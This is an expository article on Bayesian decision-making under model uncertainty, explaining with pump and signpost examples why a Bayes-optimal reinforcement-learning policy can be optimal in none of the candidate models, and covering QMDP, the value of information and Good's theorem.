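# Why the best policy under model uncertainty can be optimal in none of the candidate models

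## Candidate models, beliefs and the policy that is best on average

An agent faces model uncertainty when it must act without knowing which of several descriptions of the world is true. The Bayesian approach gives each description a probability and picks the course of action with the highest expected utility across all of them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, treat this as the ideal against which they measure practical methods. The theoretical agent AIXI also works this way, with every computable world as a possible description. The course of action that is best on average can be one that nobody who knew the true description would choose. For instance, an agent may pay for a test that would be a waste of money if the agent already knew which description was true.

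### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent sees the current state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward (a number that measures how good the result is), and the world moves to a new state. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution for the starting state, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

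A policy is a rule that says what to do after every possible history of actions and observations. In an MDP that the agent knows completely, it can ignore most of the history, because some policy that looks only at the current state and the number of steps left is always optimal. The value of a policy π in a model m, written V(m, π), is the total reward it earns there on average:

V(m, π) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

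where r₁ is the reward at the first step, and so on. (Many authors also discount later rewards by a factor below 1, which changes nothing in what follows.)

Suppose a flooded cellar has an old pump in it. Each attempt to start the pump costs 3. If the pump starts, it drains the cellar, which is worth 10, and the problem ends. The owner can also walk away at any time at no cost. An owner who knew that the pump always starts would try it and end up with 10 − 3 = 7. An owner who knew that it never starts would walk away with 0, since every attempt would lose 3.

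### Several candidates and a probability for each

Now suppose the owner doesn't know whether the pump is sound or dead. A candidate model is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions and what outcomes are worth. Here there are two candidate models, one in which the pump starts at every attempt and one in which it never starts. The owner gives each model m a weight w(m), and the weights sum to 1. In this example, each weight is 1/2.

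This problem arises in medical treatment and screening, where competing data sources are common and the choice among them can change which policy looks best. *Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021) addresses these applications by considering several models of the rewards and transitions at once.

As evidence comes in, the agent revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

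new w(m) = w(m) · P(evidence | m) ÷ Σₖ w(k) · P(evidence | k)

To get the posterior, we multiply each candidate's weight by the probability of the observed outcome under that candidate, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. With the pump, one failure reduces the weight on "sound" to 0, because a sound pump always starts. If a sound pump started only 80% of the time, one failure would reduce that weight from 1/2 to (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6, and a second would reduce it to 1/26.

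All of this assumes that the true model is one of the candidates. Arumugam and Singh state this assumption explicitly. If it is false, Bayes' rule will concentrate the weights on whichever wrong candidate fits the data best.

### The Bayes-optimal policy

The Bayes-optimal policy is the one that maximises

Σₘ w(m) · V(m, π)

that is, its value in each candidate, weighted by the candidate's probability and summed. Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, gives this definition and a helpful way to read it. The policy is optimal on the supposition that someone drew the true MDP from the agent's beliefs at the start and then left it alone. The name "mixture" will stand for the process so obtained: one draw from the posterior, kept fixed while the agent acts.

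Suppose the pump's owner follows a policy of attempting up to n times, then walking away. If the pump is sound, the first attempt succeeds and the owner gets 7. If it is dead, the owner loses 3n. The expected utility is therefore ½ × 7 − ½ × 3n = 3.5 − 1.5n, which is 2 for one attempt, 0.5 for two, and negative for three or more. Walking away at once gives 0, so the Bayes-optimal policy is to attempt once and walk away if that fails.

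If the pump is dead, the owner who follows this policy ends up at −3, while a better-informed owner would have stayed at 0. The policy is still Bayes-optimal, because, as Dimitrakakis points out, a Bayes-optimal policy need not be optimal in the true MDP. Not knowing the truth also lowers the average return, since an owner who knew beforehand whether the pump was dead would expect ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5 instead of 2. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same shortfall as typical of early learning, when the agent still has to explore.

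Averaging over the models is one rule for choosing a policy. In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues also consider several others, including choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. Under that rule the owner never touches the pump, because one attempt could result in −3, while walking away risks nothing. The puzzle about policies that are best on average arises for an agent that maximises expected utility, and that agent accepts the risk.

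### Why the policy needs a memory

After a failed attempt, the water and the pump in the cellar look the same as before, but the right action has changed from "attempt" to "walk away". A fixed rule based only on the state of the cellar could not make this switch, because it would mean either attempting forever or never attempting at all.

Such a rule can do a little better by randomising. Suppose that whenever the cellar is flooded, the owner makes an attempt with probability p and otherwise walks away for good. On average, a sound pump then yields 7p and a dead one yields −3p/(1 − p). The best p is about 0.35, which gives an expected utility of about 0.42, well short of the 2 that the owner could reach by remembering a single failure. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) contains a similar case. A gambler in a casino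 may play or leave, and the chance of winning depends on a parameter that takes one of two values with equal probability. Never playing is worth 1 and always playing is worth −45.55, while the best policy without memory randomises and reaches about 1.34.

In the pump example, a clock could replace memory, because anyone still standing in water at step two must have failed at step one, but this is specific to the example. Suppose we add a lamp by the cellar door, visible only on the way in, that glows green if the pump is sound and red if it is dead. Two owners who saw different colours could then stand in front of the same pump at the same step, and the correct action for each would depend on a colour they can no longer see. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) makes the general point that the optimal policy cannot be a function of the current state alone, because what the agent knows about its environment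 at a given time depends on past transitions.

The agent does not need to remember its whole history, because the posterior contains everything in the history that bears on which candidate is true. The physical state and the agent's current beliefs together make up an enlarged state, which Arumugam and Singh call the hyperstate. The hyperstates form an MDP of their own, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose rules are fully known. The probability of each next physical state is the average of the candidates' probabilities, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. Once the agent sees that state, Bayes' rule determines its next beliefs.

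For the pump, write (flooded, ½) for a flooded cellar and a weight of ½ on "sound". An attempt costs 3 and leads with probability ½ to (drained, 1) and with probability ½ to (flooded, 0). One solves the problem backwards:

- At (flooded, 0) another attempt loses 3 and changes nothing, so the best action is to walk away and the value is 0.
- At (flooded, ½) an attempt is worth −3 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 2. Walking away is worth 0, so the best action is to attempt.

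In the enlarged process, as in any ordinary MDP, a fixed rule is enough, so the agent no longer needs to toss a coin. This rule reproduces the policy found above. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018) states explicitly that a policy reacting only to state and belief is equivalent to a policy with memory that reacts to what the agent can observe.

The Bayes-adaptive MDP is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP the agent cannot see the full state, so it acts on a probability distribution over states, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the belief or information state. Here the hidden part of the state is which candidate model is true, and it never changes. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefit of this formulation as turning a learning problem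 into a planning problem. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore, because the values of later hyperstates already include any benefit from learning.

The pump has three possible beliefs (½, 1 and 0), but for many priors the set of beliefs is very large or infinite, and an exact solution is generally infeasible. Researchers therefore take shortcuts, and the most tempting ones average the wrong thing.

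### Policies, parameters and values

Someone who hears "average over the models" could take it to mean any of three procedures.

One could average the candidates' policies. When the cellar is flooded, the optimal action is "attempt" if the pump is sound and "walk away" if it is dead, so at even odds the owner tosses a fair coin each time. With a sound pump the owner gains ½ × 7 = 3.5 on average, and with a dead one the owner loses 3 on average before the coin lands on "walk away", so the expected utility is ½ × 3.5 − ½ × 3 = 0.25. A related method, posterior sampling, draws one candidate from the posterior, follows that candidate's optimal policy for a whole episode, and then draws again. It learns between draws, which helps a great deal in long problems. But *Knowledge is reward* notes that such an agent cannot learn to take an action that is optimal in none of the environments it considers.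 Mixing the candidates' policies therefore cannot find the best policy on average if that policy requires such an action.

One could instead average the parameters (the transition probabilities and rewards) and solve the single MDP that results. In this averaged model, the pump starts with probability ½ at each attempt. That is correct for one attempt, but the model treats attempts as independent, so it gives a probability of ½ × ½ = 1/4 that two attempts both fail. The correct probability is 1/2, because both attempts fail whenever the pump is dead. In effect, the averaged model draws a new pump from the agent's beliefs at every attempt, whereas the mixture draws one pump and keeps it. An agent using the averaged model therefore learns nothing from a failure and always values another attempt at ½ × 10 − 3 = 2.

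| Attempts before walking away | Chance that all fail: mixture | Chance that all fail: averaged model | Expected utility: mixture | Expected utility: averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/1024 | −11.5 | about 4 |

An owner who planned with the averaged model and stuck to the plan would stand in the water pulling the cord forever.

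In practice, people who use this shortcut hold the beliefs fixed while planning, act, update the beliefs and plan again. *EUBRL* (2025) calls this method "mean MDP" and describes it as simple yet effective. In the pump example, replanning rescues the owner, who sees the first attempt fail, concludes that the pump is dead and leaves. Replanning does not help when the best plan under the averaged model is never to try the pump. Suppose the cellar floods on three successive days, the owner can make one attempt each day, each attempt costs 6 and each draining earns 10. Under the averaged model, an attempt is worth ½ × 10 − 6 = −1 on each day, so an owner who replans every morning walks away every morning and never gets the evidence that would change the plan. The Bayes-optimal policy is to try the pump on the first day and continue only if it starts, which is worth ½ × (3 × 4) − ½ × 6 = 3.

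Dimitrakakis found something like this in simulations of the Chain task, a common test of exploration, with 1,000 steps and 10,000 runs. An agent that acted on the averaged model, recomputed at every step, was likely to get stuck in inferior behaviour. An agent that followed the optimal policy of a single sampled candidate earned even less total reward because it explored too much. Results improved steadily as he sampled more candidates and computed one policy to do well across all of them. This method only approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, since it considers only policies without memory between updates, but it correctly averages a policy's value across the candidates instead of averaging the models.

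The loss from planning with the averaged model depends on how much the candidates differ. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues measured this loss on machine-maintenance test problems, considering only policies that use the current state and the date. It tended to grow with the variance among the candidates' parameters, and when the candidates were very similar, the averaged model was often nearly good enough. If a pump always works in one candidate and never works in another, the candidates are about as different as they can be.

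A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value across the candidate models. This average is found by calculating the policy's value in each model separately and then averaging the results.

### When averaging the rewards is exact

There is one important case in which averaging parameters does no harm. Suppose that all candidates agree on how the world responds to actions, that they differ only in what outcomes are worth, and that nothing the agent can observe bears on the difference. Then a policy produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities, in every candidate. Averaging over candidates and averaging over sequences can happen in either order:

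Σₘ w(m) · E[ Rₘ(s₁, a₁) + Rₘ(s₂, a₂) + … ] = E[ R̄(s₁, a₁) + R̄(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where Rₘ is the reward function in candidate m and R̄ = Σₘ w(m) · Rₘ is their mean. The left side is the Bayes-optimal criterion and the right side is the value of the policy in a single MDP with the mean reward. They are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) relies on this result, adapted from Ramachandran and Amir (2007). Its system gets a fixed set of recordings of human behaviour and must infer from it what the person wants. Because no more evidence arrives, optimising the expected reward is optimal.

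Suppose instead that the pump certainly works, but the owner doesn't know whether there is wine in the cellar. Draining it is worth 10 if there is wine and 2 if there is not, at even odds. The mean is 6, so an attempt is worth 6 − 3 = 3. Calculating the value of an attempt under each candidate model and then averaging gives the same result, ½ × 7 + ½ × (−1) = 3.

The condition about observation matters, as an example shows. Suppose the owner can telephone someone who remembers whether the wine is there, and the call lowers the reward by 0.2. Calling first and starting the pump only if the answer is yes has an expected reward of ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 − 0.2 = 3.3, which is more than 3. In the model with the mean reward, there is nothing to find out, so the call only lowers the reward by 0.2.

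## How a policy can be best on average and best in no candidate model

Calling first to ask about the wine is the best policy on average, but in each candidate model another policy does better. An owner who knew there was wine would start the pump without calling, and one who knew there was none would walk away. Either would avoid losing 0.2 on the call.

### The signpost

A simpler example shows the same thing. A direct road leads a traveller to a fork, where one branch gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing. The reward is on the left branch in candidate L and on the right in candidate R, and each candidate has a weight of ½. The traveller can also reach the fork by a detour, which subtracts 1 from the traveller's total and passes a signpost that correctly marks the rewarded branch.

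| Policy | Value in L | Value in R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct road, then left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Direct road, then right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Detour, then follow the signpost | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A traveller who knew which candidate was true would take the direct road, then go left under L or right under R. The optimal policy in each candidate therefore skips the signpost. But a traveller who doesn't know which candidate is true and skips the signpost has to guess at the fork. Guessing is worth 5, while reading the signpost is worth 9.

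The answer depends on the weights and on the cost of the detour. Let p be the weight on L and c the cost. A traveller who skips the signpost takes the likelier branch and expects 10 × max(p, 1 − p). One who reads it gets 10 − c. Reading is therefore better exactly when

c < 10 − 10 × max(p, 1 − p) = 10 × min(p, 1 − p)

Without the signpost, the traveller would guess wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A wrong guess loses 10, so the right-hand side is the expected loss that the signpost prevents. If reading it reduces the payoff by 1, reading is worthwhile when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. At p = 0.95, the traveller should go straight to the fork and turn left, for an expected payoff of 9.5.

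### Three grades of mismatch

A policy mismatch occurs when the Bayes-optimal policy is optimal in no candidate, where optimality in each candidate is judged only on the histories that candidate can produce. This restriction matters in the original pump example, where the Bayes-optimal policy was to attempt once and walk away after a failure. A sound pump never failed there, so the instruction about failure made no difference if the pump was sound, and the policy earned the full 7. There was no mismatch because the policy was optimal in one of the two candidates.

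Now suppose that a sound pump starts only 80% of the time. One attempt is worth ½ × (8 − 3) − ½ × 3 = 1. After a failure, the probability that the pump is sound is 1/6. An owner who kept trying until the pump started would gain an average of 10 − 3/0.8 = 6.25 if it was sound, and any further attempt would lose at least 3 if it was dead, so continuing is worth at most 1/6 × 6.25 − 5/6 × 3, or about −1.5. The Bayes-optimal policy is still to try once and give up if the pump doesn't start. But this policy is now optimal in neither candidate model, because an owner who knew that the pump was sound would try again after a failure, and one who knew that it was dead would never try at all.

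Each step of that policy is still optimal in some candidate model, since attempting is right with a sound pump and giving up is right with a dead one. An action mismatch is stricter, because it requires the Bayes-optimal policy to take an action that is optimal in none of the candidates. This must happen at a history that has a probability above zero in every candidate when the agent follows that policy. The start of the problem always qualifies. Suppose the traveller begins at the fork and can go left, go right, or first walk to the signpost for a penalty of 1. Going left is optimal in L and going right is optimal in R. Walking to the signpost is optimal in neither, but it is best on average.

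The strictest grade is unanimity failure, in which all candidate-optimal policies agree on an action at such a history and the Bayes-optimal policy takes another. The original signpost example is a case of this, because both candidate-optimal policies start with the direct road and the Bayes-optimal policy starts with the detour. When the traveller begins at the fork, the best actions in L and R differ, so there is no unanimity failure. The payoffs and the traveller's beliefs are the same in both versions, so whether unanimity failure occurs can depend on whether "skip the signpost" is a separate step.

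Unanimity failure implies action mismatch. If every candidate-optimal policy takes action a at some history, then a is the only optimal action there in each candidate, so any other action is optimal in none. Action mismatch implies policy mismatch. Suppose a candidate reaches the history with probability q, and the Bayes-optimal action there is worse than the best one by d. A policy that copied the Bayes-optimal policy up to that point and then switched to the best continuation would gain at least q × d in that candidate. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore not optimal in that candidate or, by the same argument, in any other. The 80% pump and the traveller who starts at the fork show that neither converse holds.

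### The maximum of the average and the average of the maxima

Write V*(m) for the value of the best policy in candidate m. No policy can do better than V*(m) in that candidate, so for every policy π

Σₘ w(m) · V(m, π) ≤ Σₘ w(m) · V*(m)

This holds for every policy, including the Bayes-optimal one. For that policy, the left side is the maximum of the average, and the right side is the average of the maxima. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proves the inequality for environments where each observation can depend on the whole history, a far more general class than MDPs. Dimitrakakis uses the right side as an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal value.

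When are the two sides equal? The difference between them is

Σₘ w(m) · [V*(m) − V(m, π)]

where π is the Bayes-optimal policy. Every bracket is zero or more and every candidate has a positive weight, so the sum is zero only if every bracket is zero. That means that π is optimal in every candidate. Conversely, if any single policy is optimal in every candidate, it reaches the right side and the gap disappears.

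The gap is the value of perfect information, which is how much the agent's expected utility would rise if it were told the true candidate before acting. In the signpost example, the gap is 10 − 9 = 1, because the agent can already get this information by reading the signpost, which lowers its utility by 1. Without the signpost, the gap would be 10 − 5 = 5. In the original pump example, it was 3.5 − 2 = 1.5.

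A mismatch requires a gap, since a policy that is optimal in no candidate is not optimal in all of them. But a gap can occur without a mismatch, as in the original pump, where the gap is 1.5. The same is true of the signpost at p = 0.95, where the gap is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. The traveller goes left without reading, which is optimal in L, but would still do better on average by knowing the truth.

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) gives another such example, in which a reward is equally likely to be at either end of a chain and the agent starts nearer the left end. The Bayes-optimal policy checks the left end first, which is also optimal if the reward is there. Posterior sampling sends the agent toward the right end half the time. So following the optimal policy for a sampled model can work poorly even when the Bayes-optimal policy is optimal in one of the candidate models.

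Hutter shows that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, even when it is optimal in no candidate. No other policy does at least as well in every candidate and strictly better in one, because such a policy would have a higher weighted average, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest by definition. Hutter also shows that if another policy does better in some candidates, its losses in the rest are at least as large as its gains when both are weighted by the candidates' probabilities. For example, a traveller who switches from the detour to "direct road, then left" gains 1 in L and loses 9 in R.

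*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the condition for a partial converse. If any average of two achievable sets of values is also achievable, as it is when the agent may toss coins, then every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some choice of weights. In the original example, where the detour costs 1, weights near 0 or 1 select one of the candidate-optimal policies and weights in between select the detour. Without coin tosses, the converse can fail. Suppose the detour costs 6, so that reading the signpost yields 4 in both candidates. Neither of the other two policies in the table beats that in both, yet reading is not Bayes-optimal for any p, because 10 × min(p, 1 − p) is at most 5, which is less than the cost of the detour. If the traveller may toss a coin at the fork, they can expect 5 in both candidates, so reading is no longer Pareto-optimal.

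### Does this violate the sure-thing principle?

Unanimity failure seems to violate the sure-thing principle, a basic rule of rational choice. Under this principle, if we would prefer an option whichever way things stand, we should prefer it without knowing how they stand. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, retell the example that the statistician Leonard Savage used to introduce the principle. A businessman is thinking of buying some property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was, so he decides to buy. Similarly, the traveller would skip the signpost if L were true and also if R were true, so the principle seems to imply that the traveller should skip it.

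In Savage's theory, an act fixes what the agent gets in every possible state of the world. Each row of the table above is such an act. For instance, "Direct road, then left" gives 10 in L and 0 in R. "Skip the signpost" is not an act, because its result also depends on what the traveller does at the fork. Skipping is better than reading in L if the traveller then goes left, and in R if the traveller then goes right. A traveller who could skip the signpost and then go left in L and right in R would get 10 in both candidates, which beats the detour. But the fork looks the same in L and R, so someone who has skipped the signpost cannot follow this plan. None of the available acts beats the detour in both candidates, so the principle gives no reason to skip.

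The businessman's case would change in the same way if he had to decide, after buying but before the election, whether to build a casino or a clinic, and the right choice depended on who won. He might want to buy today if he knew the winner, whoever it was, because he would know what to build, but still do better to wait if he didn't know.

Pawitan and Lee note that the businessman's story is about dominance, in which one act is better than another in every state, whereas Savage's formal postulate compares four acts. In a race between horses A, B and C, for example, someone who prefers a bet on A to a bet on B must also prefer a bet that pays on A or C to one that pays on B or C. An agent that maximises expected utility always obeys this rule, because C adds the same amount to the expected utility of both bets. *The Sure Thing* argues that the principle is not a law of logic and can fail,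 and connects this with causality and with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the whole. Defending the detour does not require such an exception, because the traveller maximises expected utility and so obeys the principle.

Unanimity failure does, however, break one version of the principle. Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, discusses a theorem by Michael Bacharach about decision functions, which assign an action to each piece of information an agent might have. Bacharach assumed that if an agent would take the same action on learning any one of several mutually exclusive pieces of information, the agent would also take it when knowing only that one of them is true. From this he derived that agents who would act alike on the same information, and whose actions are common knowledge among them, must all take the same action.

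Two travellers provide a counterexample to that conclusion when the actions are first steps. One knows which branch has the reward and the other does not, and neither can follow the other. The informed traveller takes the direct road whichever branch it is, and the uninformed one takes the detour. They set off in different directions even though each can work out what the other will do and they would behave identically with the same information. Bacharach's assumption fails for first steps because the value of a first step depends on what the agent will know later. It holds for complete policies because, by the inequality above, a policy that is the only optimal one in every candidate is also Bayes-optimal.

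Moses and Nachum identified a different flaw in the theorem, which is that Bacharach's decision functions have to cover information that no agent in his framework could have. Tarbush repairs this by asking what an agent would do if she knew less than she does. The repair makes no difference for first steps, since the informed traveller would have to answer that he would take the detour if he knew less.

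Some planning algorithms rest on the same mistake as the argument for skipping the signpost. QMDP, for example, computes the value of taking an action now and then acting optimally in each candidate model, and averages these values across the candidates. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains that this amounts to assuming that the agent will see the hidden part of the state from the next step onwards. In the signpost example, QMDP assigns ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 to the direct road and 9 to the detour, so the agent takes the direct road. But it still lacks the missing information when it reaches the fork, where the true value of its position is 5.

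*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) explains this using value functions. In an ordinary MDP, a value function gives the value of being in a state, but this fails when the model is unknown because each value function assumes that a particular model is true. Being at the fork is worth 10 in both L and R to someone who knows which model is true, but 5 to someone who doesn't.

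*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that QMDP's estimates are at least the true values and at most the cruder estimates from averaging V*(m). At the start of the signpost problem, the true value is 9 and both estimates are 10. At the fork after the direct road, the true value and QMDP's estimate are both 5, while the cruder estimate is still 10.

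*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) goes too far in concluding that methods of this kind have no incentive to gather information. If the traveller starts at the fork, QMDP assigns 5 to going left, 5 to going right and 9 to walking to the signpost, so it chooses the signpost. QMDP assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after one step, which is true of that action. QMDP must fail when there is a unanimity failure, because an action that is strictly best in every candidate also has the highest average. It may succeed when there is only an action mismatch.

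### Two propositions about learned policies

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) applies these ideas to agents that train in a limited number of situations and then have to act in new ones. In its example, a robot has to find and feed the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through each enclosure's windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. The map contains all the necessary information, so a robot that knew how to read every map would always use it. But a robot that has seen only a few maps may misread a new one. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows, even though that is not the best policy under any one hypothesis about how to read the maps.

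Ghosh and colleagues represent this situation by the mixture, which they call an "epistemic POMDP". If one policy is optimal in every MDP that could be drawn, the agent can follow it and ignore the uncertainty. Propositions B.1 and B.2 in their appendix show how bad the results can be when no such policy exists.

By Proposition B.1, for any ε > 0 there is a posterior under which some policy is optimal with probability at least 1 − ε yet does worse on average than choosing actions at random. The construction has two candidates, A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always earns 0, while switching earns 1 in A and loses c in B. Always switching is optimal in A, but on average it earns (1 − ε) − εc per step, which is negative when c is greater than 1/ε − 1. An agent that chooses at random switches half the time, so on average it loses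 half as much.

With ε = 0.01 and c = 199, for example, always switching earns 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 per step on average, switching at random earns −0.5, and always staying earns 0. Always switching is optimal with 99% probability, yet it has the lowest expected value of the three. Always staying, the best policy on average, is optimal in B, so this example has no mismatch. The proposition shows that the probability that a policy is optimal is a poor guide to its expected value, because that probability doesn't reflect how much the policy loses when it is wrong.

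Proposition B.2 does give a mismatch. There are posteriors for which, in every state, the Bayes-optimal memoryless policy and the candidate-optimal policies have no action in common. The two candidates are equally likely, and there are three actions:

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

"Switch 1" is optimal in A and "switch 2" in B, while staying is best on average but optimal in neither. This is an action mismatch in every state, but not a unanimity failure, because the best actions in A and B differ. Unlike the best action in the signpost example, staying gives the agent no information. It is simply safe, like the best choice in the miners case that philosophers discuss. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that no method of combining the candidates' optimal policies can produce Bayes-optimal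 behaviour in such a case.

The word "memoryless" in the proposition matters. Suppose that the agent can see its rewards, remember them and act for n steps. It can try "switch 1" once, keep using it if it earns 1, and change to "switch 2" if it loses 2. This is worth

½ × n + ½ × (−2 + n − 1) = n − 1.5

which is more than 0 whenever there are at least two steps. The policy is also optimal in A, because in A the first try succeeds and the agent never changes course. With memory and visible rewards, then, the mismatch disappears from this example. In the epistemic POMDP as Ghosh and colleagues define it, the agent sees only the state and not the reward. If the states change in the same way in both candidates, there is nothing useful to remember, and staying is best among all policies.

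Restrictions of this kind are common. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* considers only policies that depend on the current state and time, because they are easier to compute, analyse and deploy. It notes that policies with memory can do better in principle, but those found by existing algorithms did worse in its tests. The signpost example doesn't need this restriction, because it compares the detour with every possible policy, including those with memory.

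### The mixture as a model

One objection is that the Bayes-optimal policy is optimal in the mixture of the candidate models, so the result no longer seems strange. In Proposition B.2, the candidates differ only in their rewards, which the agent cannot observe, so they can be replaced exactly by a single MDP with the mean rewards. In that MDP, staying earns 0 and either switch loses 0.5, so staying is optimal.

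The objection applies to the signpost too. In a candidate M, somebody tosses a fair coin before the traveller sets out, places the reward on the left or the right accordingly, and writes the result on the signpost. A traveller who was certain that M was the true model would still take the detour. The point is general under Hutter's definitions, where a candidate is anything that gives the probability of each next observation after each history of actions and observations. The mixture does this too, so it is also a candidate.

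Suppose the traveller gives M a weight of 0.2 and L and R a weight of 0.4 each. Every observation has the same probability as before, because M makes the same predictions as an even mixture of L and R. The traveller's best policy is therefore the same and still has a value of 9, but it is now optimal in one of the candidates, M, so the mismatch disappears. Any positive weight on M would have the same effect. Conversely, suppose the traveller starts out certain of M. If we then describe the two results of the coin toss as separate candidates, L and R, a mismatch appears, although the traveller's expectations and behaviour have not changed.

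So the same policy can be mismatched with one class of candidate models and not with another. Some classes, such as the one AIXI uses, contain their own mixtures, but many do not. For example, the mixture of a sound pump and a dead one is not an MDP whose only states are "flooded" and "drained", because after one failure a second becomes more likely. Dimitrakakis points out that even the MDP with averaged parameters can lie outside the class. A class that contains only L and R excludes any model in which both branches yield 5.

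The choice of class still matters when someone infers what an uncertain agent will do from what is optimal in each model. A theorem might show that the optimal traveller skips the signpost in every model where the reward's position is certain from the start. That theorem would cover L and R but not M, so it would not follow that a traveller who is unsure between L and R will skip the signpost. If a theorem also covered M, its conclusion would apply to this traveller, because the same policy is optimal for a traveller who is certain of M.

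## Seeking information and exploring

A signpost is useful only for the information it gives. People often pay for information alone, such as a blood test or a surveyor's report on a house. It is worth paying for because it may change what the buyer does next.

### Good's theorem

A gambler can work out the probability that a horse will win from a little evidence or from a lot, and each figure is correct relative to the evidence behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why the gambler should bet on the figure that uses more evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and shows that others had reached the idea before Good. Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931, and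 Frank Ramsey had proved a version in a note that he never published.

Suppose that the agent must choose one act, and that act a is worth U(a, m) if candidate m is true. Before it chooses, the agent can make an observation. Candidate m gives each possible result e the probability P(e | m). Define

f(e, a) = Σₘ w(m) · P(e | m) · U(a, m)

which is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is e.

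If the agent chooses without looking, it has to pick one act for all the results together. Adding f(e, a) over the results gives the ordinary expected utility of a, so the best the agent can do is

maxₐ Σₑ f(e, a)

If it looks first, it can pick a different act for each result. After result e, Bayes' rule gives candidate m a weight of w(m) · P(e | m) ÷ P(e), so act a is now worth f(e, a) ÷ P(e). The agent picks the act for which this is highest. Result e has a probability of P(e), which cancels the division, so looking first is worth

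Σₑ maxₐ f(e, a)

By Good's theorem, this is at least as much as the value of choosing without looking. To prove it, let a* be the best act for an agent that doesn't look. For each result e, the highest f(e, a) is at least f(e, a*), since an agent that looks can still choose a*. Adding these inequalities over all the results gives the theorem. The two values are equal only if a single act is best after every result.

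In the earlier example, the owner wondered whether there was wine in the cellar, and the odds were even. Starting the pump gained 7 if there was wine and lost 1 if there wasn't. Suppose the friend on the telephone remembers correctly 90% of the time. Each number in the first two rows and columns below is f(e, a), so the top left entry is ½ × 0.9 × 7 − ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 3.1.

| | Friend says yes | Friend says no | Sum |
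|---|---|---|---|
| Start the pump | 3.1 | −0.1 | 3 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |

The owner expects 3 from starting the pump without calling, and 3.1 from calling and starting it only after a yes. The call is worth making if it costs less than 0.1, so the price of 0.2, which was worth paying when the friend was always right, is now too high. If the friend were right only 80% of the time, the entry for starting the pump after a no would be ½ × 0.2 × 7 − ½ × 0.8 × 1 = 0.3. The owner would then start the pump whatever the friend said, so the call would be worth nothing.

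The proof makes several assumptions, which Skyrms illustrates in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must not change the world or the available acts. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has a good reason not to look. So does someone who knows that he will pick the worst available act however much he learns.

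The proof also relies on Savage's version of expected utility, in which choosing an act doesn't change the probabilities of the states of the world. Good's theorem fails in a rival theory by Richard Jeffrey, in which an agent judges an act by the probabilities conditional on performing it. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the player would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. A player who follows Jeffrey's theory takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. This player would refuse a free look inside the opaque box before choosing. After the look, taking both boxes would be the better choice whatever the player saw, and if the player is going to take both, the opaque box is probably empty.

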